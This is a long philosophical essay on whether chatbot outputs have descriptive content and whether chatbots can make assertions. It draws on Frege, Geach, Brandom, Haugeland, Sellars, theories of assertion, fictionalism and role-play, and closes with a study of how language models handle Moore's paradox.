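The case for description without commitment goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. He wrote that an assertion usually combines two things that people fail to tell apart, "the thought expressed and the assertion of its truth". In the extracts in *Some Frege Passages*, he also distinguishes judging from asserting. A person judges by inwardly recognising that a thought is true, and asserts by communicating this to someone else. People can also have a thought without judging it true, as when they wonder about something.

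Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this the "Frege point" and argued for it from the way people reason with "if". Take the station clerk's sentence, "The last train leaves at nine." Two friends are at dinner, and one of them reasons like this:

1. If the last train leaves at nine, we have to leave the restaurant by half past eight.
2. The last train leaves at nine.
3. So we have to leave by half past eight.

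At step 1 she hasn't told her friend when the train leaves, and she could say the same thing while believing that trains run until midnight. At step 2, after checking her phone, she vouches for the time. Her conclusion follows only if the words mean the same at both steps. If they didn't, she would be making the same mistake as someone who concludes that a cricket bat can fly because bats can fly. So the sentence had its full content at step 1, before she vouched for it.

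The word "or" gives the same result. "Either the last train leaves at nine or the timetable is out of date" is true if at least one half is true. Each half must therefore be true or false, although the speaker has asserted neither. Many Oxford philosophers of Geach's day held that a sentence is true or false only when someone uses it to make a statement. They could reply that each half *would* have been true or false if someone had asserted it. Geach thought this reply empty. If the words already settle whether each half would be true, then refusing to call it "true" is, in his view, a "conventionalist sulk", a phrase he borrowed from Antony Flew.

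Adding words to a sentence cannot commit the speaker to its truth. In *Frege's Point*, the blogger ocham (2010) retells Frege's example of an actor who says on stage that sea water is salt without asserting it. Adding "it is true that" makes no difference, because an actor can say that too. Geach allowed a few exceptions, such as "the fact that". Someone who asks whether Jim is aware of the fact that his wife is unfaithful also asserts that she is. But an actor can ask the same question on stage without asserting anything.

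The same goes for ChatGPT's assurance that Varghese was a real case. It added more false content to the citation, but its wording could not show any commitment to the truth. Print offers only a rough clue to whether a sentence is an assertion, according to Geach, in that readers of non-fiction presume it is one if it stands alone between full stops. Chatbot answers consist almost entirely of such sentences, so readers are likely to take them as assertions whether or not they are.

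Speaks (2009), in *The Normativity of Content and ‘the Frege Point’*, applies the point to the claim that content is itself normative, a matter of what people ought to say or think. Someone who asserts that the last train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight, has done something wrong, but someone who puts the same words after "if" has not. The content is the same in both cases, so the rule against falsehood seems to apply to asserting and believing, and not to content.

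### Brandom on content and reasons

Geach's argument shows that a sentence can have content on an occasion when nobody vouches for it. It doesn't follow that sentences would have content if nobody ever vouched for anything. Similarly, a banknote keeps its value in a drawer, but it would have none if nobody ever accepted banknotes as payment.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that content depends on vouching in this wider way. On his theory, *inferentialism*, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), a claim gets its content from its use in reasoning, which consists in what follows from it, what counts as a reason for it and what it rules out. Someone who says that the last train leaves at nine is committed to there being no train at ten, and can't consistently add that one leaves at half past nine. She is entitled to the claim if she has read the time on the timetable. Other people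 keep track of these commitments and entitlements, ask her how she knows, and expect her to take the claim back if she turns out to be wrong.

Brandom can accept the Frege point. On his account, "if" lets people put an inference into words. The friend at dinner can discuss whether a nine o'clock train would mean leaving by half past eight without committing herself to either claim. The clause after "if" gets its content from what she would commit herself to by asserting it. Unasserted uses exist, but they depend on a practice that includes assertion.

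Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, applies the theory to language models and defends the conclusion that they only simulate this practice. The argument relies on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving regularly. Children learn to talk among people who treat their mistakes as mistakes and expect them to answer for what they say. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model to reproduce statistical patterns, and Sambrotta thinks that feedback from human raters doesn't change this.

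Sambrotta's description of what models learn, mainly which words tend to follow others, fits pretraining better than later stages that reward correct answers. But Sambrotta could accept that models are rewarded for correct answers and still deny that they are answerable for them. If models don't take part in the practice of giving reasons, then by Brandom's standard they don't understand their sentences. The bigger difficulty is that those sentences may still have content, supplied by the people who do take part. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, draws on Brandom but allows that models may refer to things successfully and still produce false or unstable claims about them. On that reading, a model's words can be about the world even though the model isn't accountable for them.

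### Giving a damn

Another American philosopher, John Haugeland, approached commitment from the possibility of error. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis published in 2006, he discusses *intentionality*, the property of being about something. Intentionality is *derivative* if a thing gets it from something else that already has it, and *original* otherwise. A map, for example, gets its intentionality from the people who make and use maps. Something must have the original kind, or there would be none to pass on. Haugeland argued that explaining original intentionality means explaining how the things themselves can determine whether someone is right or wrong about them.

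Haugeland used science to illustrate the answer. A theory in physics allows only some of the readings that an instrument might give. When researchers get a reading that the theory forbids, they have to find a fault in the experiment or the theory. Someone who didn't mind the conflict couldn't be a scientist, because nothing would count for them as the theory's failing. Haugeland called minding it "giving a damn". If years of effort don't remove the conflict, scientists need a deeper kind of responsibility, which is to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.

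Haugeland made a similar argument about chess. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him as saying that players need a "resilient ability" to tell whether events on the board accord with the rules. If a rook moves diagonally, a player has to be able to see that something has gone wrong and refuse to accept it. If the players accepted whatever happened, there would be no rooks on the board, just pieces of wood.

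Haugeland's best-known remark about machines is that computers "don't give a damn". The lecture notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* link this to their lack of a self that experience could diminish or enlarge. Haugeland thought that some stories make sense only to someone who knows guilt, shame or embarrassment, and that a translator without such feelings would mistranslate an embarrassing story. That prediction has failed, since current models translate such stories well, but the argument about error doesn't depend on it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, revives the argument for language models, claiming that caring and taking responsibility make understanding possible. On this view, nobody could build a system that understands and add the caring later.

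It is hard to test a model for this kind of commitment, partly because, according to *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring* (2017), Haugeland never gave a clear account of it. In the interview, he says that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. That compares a person's behavior with the mechanism underneath a computer's behavior. A chatbot that declines a request is still running its program, just as a person who refuses an order is still relying on neurons that work as they always do. Haugeland called the idea that conscience is just another rule with a higher priority "absurd, and even vile." He may have been right, but he gave little argument for this in the interview.

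In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a related distinction. He uses *reckoning* for the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and he includes deep learning in it. The University of Toronto summarizes *judgment* as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". More computing power would not turn reckoning into judgment, because the obstacle is how algorithms engage with the world, according to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*.

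*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that this conception of judgment is highly idealised. It is certainly too demanding a condition for describing things. A clerk who reads out a departure time at the end of a long shift isn't deliberating, but the traveller still learns when the train leaves. Smith's distinction is more useful for deciding what work to entrust to a machine.

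### Committed authors and committed communities

These arguments can seem to support either of two claims. The *author thesis* is that words or marks describe the world only if whoever produced them is committed to their truth. The *practice thesis* is that words or marks describe the world only if their content comes from a practice in which some people commit themselves to claims and answer for them.

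Frege's example of an actor refutes the author thesis. When the actor says on stage that the last train leaves at nine, his sentence is about trains and might be true, but he isn't committing himself to its truth, so audience members who rely on it and miss a train can't blame him. A defender could retreat to the weaker claim that the producer must be *able* to make commitments, as the actor is offstage.

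A printed table of logarithms is a problem for this weaker claim too. The logarithm of 2 to base 10 is 0.3010 to four places. Suppose a typesetting machine swaps the last two digits and prints 0.3001. The entry is false, and anyone who converts it back will get about 1.996 instead of 2. Yet nobody ever believed the wrong figure, and the machine can't commit itself to anything. The entry has content because people calculate with logarithms and correct one another's results, as the practice thesis implies.

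Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees on a freezing morning is wrong, even though no one has vouched for the temperature that day. Without its numbered scale, the liquid would still rise and fall with the temperature, but its height would be neither right nor wrong. The scale comes from people's practice of measuring temperature.

The parrot is less clear-cut. The blogger rodney, in *The Space of Reasons*, describes one trained to say "it's raining" when it rains, and denies that it asserts anything. By Brandom's standard, the bird doesn't grasp the sentence either, since it can't infer wet pavements from rain. But its trainer taught it an English sentence and when to say it. If a garden sprinkler prompts the bird to say "it's raining", it seems fair to call the words false. The frog's croak happens to sound like "rain", but it isn't false on a dry night, because nobody taught the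 frog the word.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, describes a human version of the parrot, someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its output, which seems right. His claim that the meaning comes from whoever interprets the signs is less convincing. Egyptologists can misread an inscription, so their reading can't be what gives it its meaning. Its meaning comes from how the ancient scribes used the signs.

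The practice thesis is therefore much better than the other for words and other public signs, but it may not hold for what goes on inside an animal or a network. *The Vector Grounding Problem* adopts a theory on which edge-detecting neurons in the visual system can misrepresent what is there without any community first holding them to account.

### Picturing, and chatbots with and without sources

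A community could give reasons for its claims even if those claims had little connection to the world, as astrologers do. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom built on, thought language also needs a more physical connection to things. Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing* explains Sellars's distinction between *signifying*, which belongs to the practice of giving reasons, and *picturing*, a causal relation in which objects shape words or internal states into something like a map of those objects.

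Sellars imagined a robot that sends out high-frequency radiation, records the reflections on a tape, adds inferences to the tape, and uses the result to steer. As the robot moves around, the tape becomes a better map of its surroundings. Sachs argues that people need something like this as a source of "cognitive friction", since reasoning alone can show that two claims conflict but not which one fits the facts. The robot can have its map without being committed to anything. But Sellars didn't count this kind of mapping, which he called picturing, as meaning, and he held that people who call a picture correct or incorrect are already applying rules of criticism.

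Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the related possibility that a model's internal states could represent real things by sharing their structure, even though the model has received only text. Othello-GPT is a small example of the kind of evidence that would support this, since the network uses its internal map of the board much as the robot uses its tape.

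*Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, argues that a language model without tools does not take part in picturing. It has inherited the results of other people's contact with the world, but has no way of its own to check a claim against the thing it is about. The essay's example is "Matter of Bourguignon", another invented case that reached a court in a lawyer's brief. Legal writing had supplied the form of the citation, and nothing in the process required a ruling to exist. If the model is connected to a case database, a camera or a laboratory instrument, it can become part of a larger system that is corrected by the objects it describes.

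This identifies the right difference but overstates it. A model without tools answers "Madrid" because Madrid is the capital of Spain and many people have written so. If Spain had moved its capital a century ago, the training text and the answer would both be different. The answer is therefore causally connected to the world, though only indirectly and only up to the date of the training text. The Varghese citation has no comparable connection to any ruling of that name.

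Access to a database gives a model a shorter and more current connection to the world. But a search doesn't change what a sentence means: "Varghese is a real case" means the same with or without it. A search also doesn't make the model committed to its answer, just as a thermometer isn't committed to its reading. *The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly argues that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't give the model new powers of reference merely because another part of the system moves around. Sources can make a chatbot's descriptions more reliable, but it can produce descriptions without them.

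### Is a chatbot's answer a piece of fiction?

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant denies that chatbot output represents the world directly. He asks what a language model is a model *of*, in the sense that a set of equations can be a model of a pendulum, and concludes that the answer depends on norms about the model's proper use. Resemblance doesn't determine what a model represents, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. The user's intentions don't determine it either, because someone who uses that map to get around Brussels is misusing a map of Lisbon.

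Ruyant argues that, by those norms, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by selecting training data and rewarding some answers over others. When a chatbot answers a question, it generates an imaginary member of this class, and the user takes part in a fiction about how a conversation with a helpful assistant would go. A generated letter becomes an actual letter when a person signs and sends it, just as an engineer's imagined bridge becomes real when someone builds it. Ruyant suggests that a medical chatbot would be less misleading if it presented itself as a fictional human doctor, because users would then notice the pretence.

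Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the output represents language and not the world, and admits that they are debatable. The first is that tokens often aren't meaningful units, as when a model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". But the letters of "Madrid" don't stand for parts of the city either, and the word still refers to it. The second is that models learn from texts and not from the things described, but historians of ancient Rome also learn from texts. The third is that the makers call them models of *language*. But the makers also offer them to the public as a way to find things out, and on Ruyant's own theory, makers' instructions and established use both help set the norms. He treats fact-finding as a misuse that vendors encourage, but it is now so common that the norm may well have changed.

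Ruyant also infers that making things up isn't a defect in a language model, because nobody designed it to be accurate about the world. This inference fits badly with his own account, which lists factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. An answer to a legal question that cites an invented ruling is a bad answer, so a model that produces one has misrepresented the class of appropriate texts.

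Even if every conversation with a chatbot were a fiction, the chatbot's sentences could still describe the world. A novelist can write that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and the sentence is true, although she isn't vouching for it because it's part of a novel. Ruyant may be right about what people do when they chat with a model, but given the Frege point, he can't draw conclusions about content from that alone.

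### Does language describe anything?

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Barenholtz makes the far more radical claim that words get their meaning by generating further words, images and, in the end, coordinated action, rather than by pointing to things. He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script and find an algorithm that predicts the right-hand side of each tablet from the left. They would have discovered a remarkable structure in the script without learning what any of it means. Language models, he argues, have revealed the same self-predicting structure in human language. A model gives each word a position relative to other words, with "no meaning stored inside", and this is enough for it to produce language. Barenholtz infers that human language works this way too.

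Two readers replied below the essay. John Bishop, drawing on the linguist Roy Harris, objected that a model captures the structure of an archive of what people once said, which is not the same as language. Phillip Hart argued that the structure exists because people built it while talking about things around them. Children hear "mummy" used for a particular person before they learn how the word combines with others.

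Hart's objection seems decisive against inferring meaning from prediction. Suppose the left side of a tablet lists deliveries of grain, five sacks and then seven, and the right side gives the total, twelve. An algorithm could predict every total without any contact with grain. The tablet would still be about sacks, and the totals would be predictable largely because sacks add up. If the scribe had miscounted and the second delivery was really six sacks, the incorrect total of twelve would be just as predictable.

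Barenholtz can't avoid describing the world by appealing to coordinated action either. Two friends can rely on the sentence "The last train leaves at nine" and meet at the station at ten to nine, as planned. If the train left at eight, they will have missed it, and the obvious explanation is that the sentence was false.

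## Can a chatbot assert something?

An *assertion*, also called a statement or claim, is the speech act of putting something forward as true. The definition of assertion partly determines whether a chatbot resembles the station clerk, who makes assertions, or the printed timetable, which does not. Philosophers' definitions fall into three families, which tie assertion to belief, to a rule or to a commitment.

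### Belief, rule or commitment

A speaker can assert something she doesn't believe, as when a clerk lies by giving a traveller a time she thinks is wrong. Some early accounts, on which a speaker asserts only what she believes, are therefore too strict. A more plausible requirement is that she be capable of believing or disbelieving what she asserts, and that asserting it expresses belief, sincerely or not. Paul Grice's account, as Williams and Bayne set it out in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), also requires three intentions. The speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, illustrates this with someone who shouts "Fire!" to warn a theatre audience. Someone who shouts the same word because of a nervous tic has none of these intentions, even if the audience leaves.

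By this standard, a chatbot asserts "Madrid is the capital of Spain" only if it can have beliefs about capitals and intentions about its user. A true sentence that the user comes to believe isn't enough, because a person who shouts "Fire!" involuntarily can also be right and make an audience leave a theatre, without asserting anything.

Timothy Williamson defines assertion by a rule: one should assert something only if one knows it. Other philosophers replace knowledge in the rule with truth, belief or justified belief. Someone who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, though a bad one, so whether a chatbot can assert something depends on whether the rule applies to it, not on whether it knows anything. If the rule applies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" may well comply, while ChatGPT's false statement that Varghese is a real case was an assertion that broke the rule. If the rule doesn't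 apply, neither output was an assertion, just as a cat that knocks a bishop along a diagonal hasn't made a chess move.

John MacFarlane calls rules about when to assert something "upstream" and the obligations that result "downstream". Commitment accounts define assertion by its downstream obligations. Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to swearing an affidavit, which exposes a person to penalties if the statement is false. In everyday talk the penalty is usually a loss of reputation. Shapiro, in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, points out that exposure to penalties doesn't oblige anyone to give reasons. A detective who offers to eat his hat if Smith turns out to be innocent can refuse to discuss the evidence and tell people to wait and see. On Brandom's account, someone who *asserts* that Smith is guilty does owe a justification or a retraction when challenged, and also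 licenses other people to rely on the claim in their own assertions.

In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili combines these ideas. A speaker asserts a content if she utters an expression with that content, thereby presents it as true, and thereby commits herself to it. Commitment has two parts. *Accountability* means that others may criticise her if the content is false, and *discursive responsibility* means that she has to show that it is true if someone legitimately challenges it. A speaker can have either one without the other. A man who maliciously guesses that two absent colleagues are in bed together deserves criticism if he knew better, but he can answer "How do you know?" by saying that it was only a guess. Someone who agrees, purely as an exercise, to defend Jonathan Swift's proposal to eat children has to produce arguments, but nobody may criticise him for saying something false.

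An example from Peter Pagin shows why presenting a content as true is a separate condition for assertion. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" takes on all the responsibilities of asserting that Socrates never existed, without quite saying so.

The Madrid answer meets much of Marsili's definition. It has the right content on most of the theories of reference. It presents that content as true, in the sense that people would call the answer incorrect if the capital were somewhere else. A user can properly ask "How do you know?", and the chatbot will usually give reasons, or retract the answer if the user offers good evidence against it. But it is doubtful whether the chatbot *undertakes* anything, since it can give reasons on request without being obliged to. Schlangen (2025) stated this worry in a keynote lecture: "If it cannot have consequences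 when broken, it's not a commitment."

### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert something only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. Base models don't meet this requirement, because pretraining favours likely text, whether or not it is true. Developers can make describing the world part of the function of a model's answers by post-training it for correctness or for "groundedness" (support from sources). Williams and Bayne add that people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative often enough. But Butlin and Viebahn are right to say only that such models *may* meet the requirement, since raters also reward answers that please them.

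The requirement about sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. According to Williams and Bayne, people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training may make the chatbot sensitive to this, because human ratings shape its later answers. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. The chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, for the loss to be bad for it.

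They explain why this matters with an imaginary thermometer that has a feedback button. Users press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to users' judgments of its accuracy, but it seems odd to say that the users punished it or that it was asserting the temperature.

Correcting a chatbot looks much like pressing the button. When a user types that an answer is wrong, the complaint is added to the text the model continues, which makes an apology and a new answer likely. The model's weights stay the same, so the next user may get the same mistake. If the developer collects such complaints and retrains the model on them, the mistake becomes rarer for everyone. A clerk who loses her job for misdirecting passengers is worse off whether or not she becomes more accurate. Retraining makes a model more accurate, but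 nobody has shown that it leaves the model worse off. What developers call a "penalty" in training is a number in a formula.

A sanction may not have to hurt the speaker, though. Marsili says that damage to speakers' reputations matters because it gives them a reason to avoid falsehoods, which keeps assertion useful. Retraining could serve the same purpose without hurting a chatbot, if it kept the chatbot accurate. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that recalibration keeps a thermometer accurate too, and the thermometer still asserts nothing. That shows that responding to feedback isn't enough for assertion, but not that a speaker must also be capable of being harmed. As Williams and Bayne observe, the thermometer also can't explain its readings, defend them, or switch between stating a temperature and merely supposing one. If it could do all of that, it would be less clear that it asserted nothing.

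People can also assert things when they can't be punished for lying, as when a dying man says where he buried his savings. Butlin and Viebahn can still count this as an assertion, since he is the kind of being that others can sanction, even if they can't do so in time. On Marsili's account, it is enough that others would be entitled to criticise him. If this entitlement doesn't depend on whether criticism matters to the speaker, a chatbot comes closer to asserting than Butlin and Viebahn allow.

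*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats being an asserter as a standing that people confer when they keep track of one another's commitments, not as a capacity that a system has or lacks. On this view, technical improvements alone could not make a chatbot an asserter, but people could presumably confer the standing on a machine. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either chatbots don't speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Broadening the definition would be easy, but it would achieve little if, as Butlin and Viebahn worried, praise and blame made no difference to the chatbot.

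### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne think that both sides have a strong case. Chatbots are informative, and they produce recognisably different kinds of speech, such as questions, warnings, quotations and stories. People who complain about hallucinations seem to assume that the chatbot presents some sentences as facts, because they don't object in the same way to false sentences in a story they asked for. Chatbots also behave rather like people who make assertions. They generally give reasons for their earlier statements, avoid blatantly contradicting them, and retract them in response to good criticism.

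Chatbots may be unable to assert anything, because they may not understand their sentences, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to reason about what their users think, and may fall outside the norms of assertion. Anyone who thinks chatbots do assert things has to answer these objections, while those who disagree should explain why chatbots seem to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest revising the theory of assertion to remove its bias towards humans. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out the revised theory nor shown that it would be better.

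Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, *proto-assertion*, which they take from child development. A toddler whose parent asks what she did today may answer "zoo!" This resembles her older brother's statement that he went to the zoo, but she may only partly understand the word, and she has little idea of what her listener knows or that she has a reputation to protect. They compare her to a child who can take a few wobbly steps but is not quite a walker. They think chatbots are also somewhere between asserting and not asserting, though with a different mix of abilities.

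Williams and Bayne argue that most of the objections show only that chatbots have the relevant abilities in part. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red from how people reason about it, and a model trained on text might too. On intentions, they cite research on "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as naming a country's capital. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by altering these states. Such a state functions partly like an intention to name a capital, although it isn't an intention about what the user should believe.

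*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) defends the objection about users' minds. It argues that models cannot learn causal relations, that understanding other minds means understanding causes, and that speech acts require understanding other minds. Williams and Bayne would reply that children under three arguably can't reason about other people's beliefs either, and that adults often get by in conversation with much cruder methods.

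Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that there can be partial speech acts, since a bet, for example, has either been made or it hasn't. Williams and Bayne answer that the abilities behind assertion clearly develop by degrees, which is true of children. But a user who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants to know whether anyone takes responsibility for the dose it gives, and calling the answer a "proto-assertion" doesn't settle that. The category also groups very different cases. A chatbot can defend a claim far better than a toddler can, while the toddler has things she cares about and will grow into someone whom others hold to her word.

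In terms of Marsili's conditions, a chatbot's answer presents a claim as true, and the chatbot can produce a defence of it, but there is little evidence that the chatbot is committed to the claim. This is roughly the reverse of Pagin's sentence about Socrates, which commits the speaker without presenting anything as true.

### Respect and agency

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion depends on a moral relationship between speakers. The argument uses Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity, in which people try to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative. A speaker has *discursive respect* for a listener if she gives proper weight to the listener's goal in the conversation and acts accordingly. The argument runs as follows:

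1. Cooperative speakers have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert anything.

Almotahari defends the second step with a test. In a joint activity, people who receive respect ought to return it, or they take advantage of the other person's effort. Someone who asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, then walks off while she is explaining, treats her badly, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering does not treat the chatbot badly. Almotahari concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for people, since people owe chatbots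 none.

He accepts that people can learn from chatbots, perhaps as they learn from a reliable clock. He says calling the output "quasi-assertion" wouldn't help, because the output would still lack the cooperation through which people pass on knowledge at their best. He also restricts "assertion" to a technical sense, so a toddler's "zoo!" may not qualify either. His conclusion is therefore compatible with chatbots asserting things in the ordinary sense.

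Closing the tab is weak evidence even for the narrower conclusion. Almotahari allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a small child without the child owing any in return, because it isn't unfair for the adult to make most of the effort. If a chatbot loses nothing by making all the effort, that isn't unfair either, and the user would owe it nothing even if it had something like respect. Almotahari suggests that people owe respect only to beings whom disrespect can harm. That may explain why closing the tab is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's answers take account of what the user wants to find out.

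Almotahari also questions whether models understand truth, using a comparison from Michael Dummett. A person who could sort final chess positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, he argues, understanding truth includes knowing how to regulate one's assertions to get things right for a listener, which requires discursive respect. Yet he accepts that some people understand the role of truth in conversation and are indifferent to it. Understanding truth is therefore different from respecting a listener, even if people who do one normally do the other.

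Another objection is that chatbots cannot perform speech acts because they lack intentions and interests of their own. Williams and Bayne cite the philosopher Reto Gubelmann among those who hold this view. The argument, which has a Kantian background, is that speaking is a kind of acting, and only a being with goals of its own can act. Even a simple organism works to maintain itself, whereas an artifact serves purposes its makers gave it. On this view, a chatbot cannot be a speaker, however good its sentences are.

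But a bacterium maintains itself and asserts nothing, so self-maintenance isn't enough to make something a speaker. The argument would have to show that it is necessary, and it is hard to see why telling someone the capital of Spain should require a drive to stay in existence. The origin of a goal can't be decisive either, since evolution gave people many of theirs. A better version of the argument would say that asserting requires being able to treat a claim as one's own. Leighton similarly distinguishes *responsiveness* to norms, which includes adjusting to corrections, from *ownership*, which means treating one's claims as commitments. He thinks language models have only responsiveness, so he counts them as participants in linguistic practice but not as speakers who are responsible for what they say.

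### Make-believe and role play

Perhaps nobody asserts anything in a chat with a machine, and users only pretend that somebody does. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops this idea from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In a children's game, the carpet is a prop that prompts the players to imagine lava. People also use make-believe to learn about real things, as when someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Mallory calls this "prop-oriented" make-believe and thinks chatbots work the same way. On this view, the text on the screen is literally meaningless, but users imagine that a character has told them something. They can learn from it because the program's output depends reliably on the facts.

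The theory doesn't imply that users are deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she may have been more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and would rather not have a colleague watching.

A fictionalist can hold that the text is meaningful and that users pretend only that somebody is asserting it. But the theory fits some ordinary users badly. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and relied on the answer in court, which isn't how people treat a game. Mallory accepts that some users are mistaken, and compares chatbots with pocket calculators, whose displays people also treat as answers to questions. Williams and Bayne object that this treats a chatbot as just a more convincing prop,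 although it has far more of the abilities that assertion involves than a calculator does.

Even if every user were only pretending that a chatbot was talking to them, that alone wouldn't show that the chatbot wasn't asserting anything. A hotel receptionist who tells a guest over the telephone when breakfast ends is asserting something, even if he mistakes her voice for a recording and only pretends that someone is talking to him.

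Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue instead that the pretence is in the model's output. A hidden prompt describes a helpful, knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character would. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris" because that character would. They hold that it is "role-play all the way down" and that the model has no beliefs or intentions in a literal sense, so it can neither lie nor assert a falsehood in good faith.

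A chatbot is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a character than an actor with a script. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. Each answer has to fit the earlier ones, but the chatbot need not have chosen an object. If the user gives up, is told the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A person who switched objects like this would be cheating. The example suggests that a chatbot can produce a series of consistent statements about "its" object when there is no object for them to be true of.

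Shanahan and colleagues also use repeated sampling to distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will probably name France as champions every time, as a well-informed person would have in 2018. When a model makes something up, its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The Varghese citation was probably made up in this way. Repeated sampling helps find unreliable answers. But a stopped clock also gives the same answer every time, so a steady answer isn't necessarily an assertion.

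They restrict their argument to base models and say that its application to models with further training is unclear. That is a serious restriction, because companies now train chatbots extensively to act as one particular assistant. Someone playing a role can also still make assertions. An actor who takes a job at a real station and plays a cheerful clerk all day makes assertions when he answers travellers' questions about trains. His answers are assertions because he is answerable for them out of character as well, but it is hard to say who a chatbot is out of character. A later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), accepts that the gap between role play and the real thing can narrow, for example if an agent has a longer lifetime and a persistent memory.

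### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet the sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, then denies that belief in the second. The oddness disappears if she is only reading the first half aloud, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't express belief in it.

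In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether language models distinguish asserting from reading. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models whose weights anyone can download. For each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote a Moorean sentence (ending "but I don't believe that"), an ordinary one ("but that's okay") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). The models judged whether each sentence made sense when said by a speaker called Robin. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the contradictions least often and the Moorean ones at a rate in between, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences made little difference, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

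The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks each student to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's line is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table shows how much this setting changed the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, when the models did and did not generate reasoning first.

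| Robin's sentence in the classroom | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary ("but that's okay") | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, but not from the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

The two control sentences matter because the classroom setting might have made any remark seem more acceptable. The setting had a much larger effect on the sentence Robin was reading than on the controls, so most of the models were responding to the difference between reading and asserting.

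Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models reached their answers by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each. In a separate task, the model read what Robin had said and rated how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings often didn't match. Suppose the evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin believes it isn't. Most models rated her likely to say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet in the second task, many of the same models inferred from that Moorean sentence that Robin was in just this situation.

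Generating reasoning made the problem worse. When the models reasoned, they accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning. In the tests of wording and context, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and were applying a remembered rule. However, their test used only English sentences built from templates, larger commercial models might do better, and written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

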